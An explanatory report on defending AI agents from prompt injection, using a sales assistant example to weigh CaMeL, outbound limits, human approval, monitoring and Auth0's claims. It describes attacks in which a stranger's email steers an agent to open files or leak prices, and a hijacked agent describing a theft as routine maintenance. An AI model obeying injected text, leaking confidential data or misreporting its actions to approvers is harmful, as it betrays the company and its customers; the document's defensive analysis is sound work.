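CaMeL, a design published in 2025, lets one system use both the email and the pricing file while preventing the email from controlling what happens next. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives Dana's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program that lists the steps. A separate, quarantined model extracts information from the outside text but can't change the steps. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.

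For Dana's request, the program might find tomorrow's meeting, look up the customer, fetch recent messages, open the pricing file, write a briefing and save a draft reply. If an email contains an instruction to open the finance folder, the folder stays closed because the program has no step that opens it.

An attacker can still influence the information that the program uses. The email might cause the quarantined model to put the company's lowest price in the draft, which the program would then save as one of its normal steps. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of information with its source and the people who may read it. Before saving the draft, the interpreter can check whether the buyer may see everything in it, and block the save if the text includes data from the pricing file.

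CaMeL protects an agent's actions better than the accuracy of its output. If the buyer's email falsely claims that a competitor has offered a lower price, the claim can still end up in Dana's briefing. CaMeL also depends on someone writing sensible rules and labelling the data correctly. It doesn't help if a thief steals the tokens and calls the systems directly.

Usefulness drops most on tasks whose steps depend on outside text. If Dana writes "do whatever the buyer asks in this email", the planning model can't plan much without reading the email. The interpreter can also refuse late, because it checks the rules only when it is about to call a tool. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking plans before they run.

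CaMeL has been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of ordinary agent tasks and prompt injection attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences: removing unneeded tools, marking outside text, and repeating the user's instructions after that text. CaMeL reduced task success, but the loss was "comparatively modest" and should shrink as models get better at writing programs.

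The manufacturer can't use that result to estimate its own loss, which depends on how many of Dana's requests a model can plan in advance. It could measure this by replaying a week of those requests. CaMeL may also add less security to a newer model that already resists most injections, although its protection doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack.

### Blocking the ways out

A hijacked assistant that has read a pricing file still has to send the prices to the attacker. Outbound limits block this step by letting the assistant connect only to approved destinations. OpenAI argues that permission to analyse customer records is incomplete without such a limit.

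These limits don't prevent damage inside the company, such as false notes or deleted files. They also fail if an approved destination passes data on, as a Microsoft Teams address did in EchoLeak. If the assistant ever gets permission to send mail, the buyer will have to be an approved recipient, and the list of destinations would then allow a leak of the lowest price to that buyer as well as a proper quote.

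How much a short list of approved sites limits an agent depends on its job. The list would have almost no effect on Dana's assistant, but it would make an agent that researches new customers on the web nearly useless, and someone would have to handle constant requests to extend it. Broad rules can also break internal work. For example, Noyan points out that a ban on all web requests would stop companies from sending database results to internal web addresses.

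### Human approval

Approval comes just before an action takes effect, so it can stop a payment or an email but can't undo what the agent has already read. It also depends on the person paying attention. In the best available data, users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to a company post cited by Parkinson and colleagues.

A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them, though people often treat such figures as proof. It would be a good result if 93% of the requests were reasonable. Researchers would have to measure fatigue by planting harmful requests and counting how many of them people approve, ideally after different numbers of harmless ones. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a similar study but haven't carried it out. South's argument about fatigue is plausible, but it is also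 based on reasoning rather than measurement.

Careful approval takes a lot of time. If 40 account managers each receive 10 requests a day and spend 15 seconds on each, the team spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. If they spend a full minute checking the details of each request, the total rises to nearly seven hours. The load would be heavier with the advertising agent in South's example, where one instruction to reallocate a budget could produce hundreds of actions within seconds.

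Companies can reduce the burden of approving an agent's actions by setting fixed limits for routine ones and asking a person only about unusual ones. An existing OpenID standard lets companies send such requests to the employee's phone while the agent continues with other work. Parkinson and colleagues recommend writing these requests from facts held by the software that issues permissions, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as routine maintenance. In their simulated attack, the owner receives one request for access to 22 private repositories during a job that only involves summarising public reports. Most people would probably refuse that request, even when tired.

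### Monitoring and McMullen's example

Monitoring looks for behaviour that differs from normal work, but an attack can look the same as normal work. Leigh McMullen gives the example in Computer Weekly of an agent that uploads and encrypts old files, just as ransomware would. McMullen adds that the iPhone has an ordinary feature that does the same.

Suppose the manufacturer's IT department runs this job every quarter to free up disk space. An alarm strict enough to catch an attacker starting the same job through a hidden instruction would also go off every quarter, and staff would learn to ignore it.

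The differences are who asked for the job, who owns the cloud account and who holds the encryption key. The manufacturer can control all three by accepting the job only from the IT department's schedule, allowing uploads only to its own account and keeping the key where the agent can't change or delete it. An attacker who triggers the job would then produce an archive that the manufacturer can restore. The manufacturer should also withdraw the permission between runs, since McMullen warns that an agent that keeps it indefinitely is "one prompt away" from misuse.

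Monitoring is more useful when an agent does something unrelated to its task, such as opening payroll files while preparing a sales briefing. It also has to be fast. Andrew Pade of Commonwealth Bank told Computer Weekly that an AI tool had cut the bank's median detection time by two hours, which helps against attacks that unfold over days. But the thieves who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes. To limit a theft that quick, an alert has to stop the agent automatically. Otherwise it only helps with the clean-up.

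Investigating false alarms is the main running cost. If the manufacturer's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and 1% of the tasks trigger a false alarm, staff have 10 alarms to investigate. At 20 minutes each, that takes more than three hours a day, perhaps for months without a real attack. Detailed logs contain employees' prompts and customers' data, so OpenAI advises companies to keep records of decisions and remove sensitive content where possible. This protects privacy but may leave investigators without the text that caused an incident.

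### Whether agents must be either useful or secure

Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* calls the trade-off in its title a false choice. Auth0 belongs to Okta and sells identity products for agents. The paper argues that agents are useful because they work across systems that companies used to keep separate, and that this separation protected the data. An agent with access to both sales and payroll can open the payroll system, which a stolen sales login can't. Restricting an agent to one system, the paper says, would make it "safe but useless".

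The number of systems an agent can access is a poor measure of the danger it poses. An agent with access only to Dana's mailbox could save her a great deal of time, but it would be far from safe if it could send mail, because the mailbox alone would then supply all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Dana's actual assistant reads from five systems but can't send anything, and may well be safer.

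Auth0 cites 10,000 simulated attacks in support of its argument but doesn't explain how the simulation worked, so the result is weak evidence. Auth0 also says that an attack that works once on an agent will work every time. Published tests contradict this, since the same attack on the same model often fails on one attempt and succeeds on another.

It proposes judging each action by its context. For example, an agent could use the customer and payroll systems together, but couldn't export customer data on instructions from an email attachment. This is a good rule, but the systems that enforce permissions can't apply it without information about where the instruction came from, which an ordinary agent's token doesn't carry. A design such as CaMeL tracks this information, but performs worse on some tasks.

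Some controls reduce an agent's usefulness much more than others. Blocking outside pictures removes nothing Dana would miss, and withholding permission to send mail adds one click per message. Removing the pricing file makes her briefings noticeably worse. No design can remove the trade-off between security and usefulness when the job requires an agent to read strangers' text, use confidential data and act without waiting for a person. Gartner expects that by 2030 executives will make security chiefs forecast "control friction", the productivity lost to security measures. Such forecasts would be valuable because hardly anyone publishes these figures for agents now.

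### Measured benefits and recommendations on principle

| Control | Evidence that it helps | Evidence on its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping outside text from choosing actions | Substantially better than three simpler defences on a benchmark | Modest loss of task success on the same benchmark |
| Safeguards around the model | Cut successful single attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in one coding test | No comparable figure |
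| Accepting tokens only from approved addresses | Kept the Drift thieves out of Okta's Salesforce account | No comparable figure |
| Permissions chosen for each task | Accurate labels for 60 synthetic requests, but no test against attacks | At least one wrong permission in 15% of those requests |
| Elastic least privilege | A simulated example | A simulated example |
| Monitoring | One bank's report of faster detection, not specific to attacks on agents | No comparable figure |
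| Separate identities, token exchange, splitting, outbound limits, approval | Mostly argument from principle | Mostly argument from principle |

A recommendation based only on principle can still be sound. Nobody needs a trial to show that an expired token no longer works, and the manufacturer can check in an afternoon whether its network blocks an unapproved address. It is harder for the manufacturer to check whether it has found every address and every token.

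Measurements matter much more for controls that depend on judgement. A person who approves requests, a classifier that sets permissions and an alarm that flags odd behaviour will all make mistakes, and their value depends on how many. The manufacturer has no published error rates that it could apply to Dana's assistant. Until it measures its own, it would be unwise to rely on any one of these controls alone to protect the pricing file from a stranger's email.
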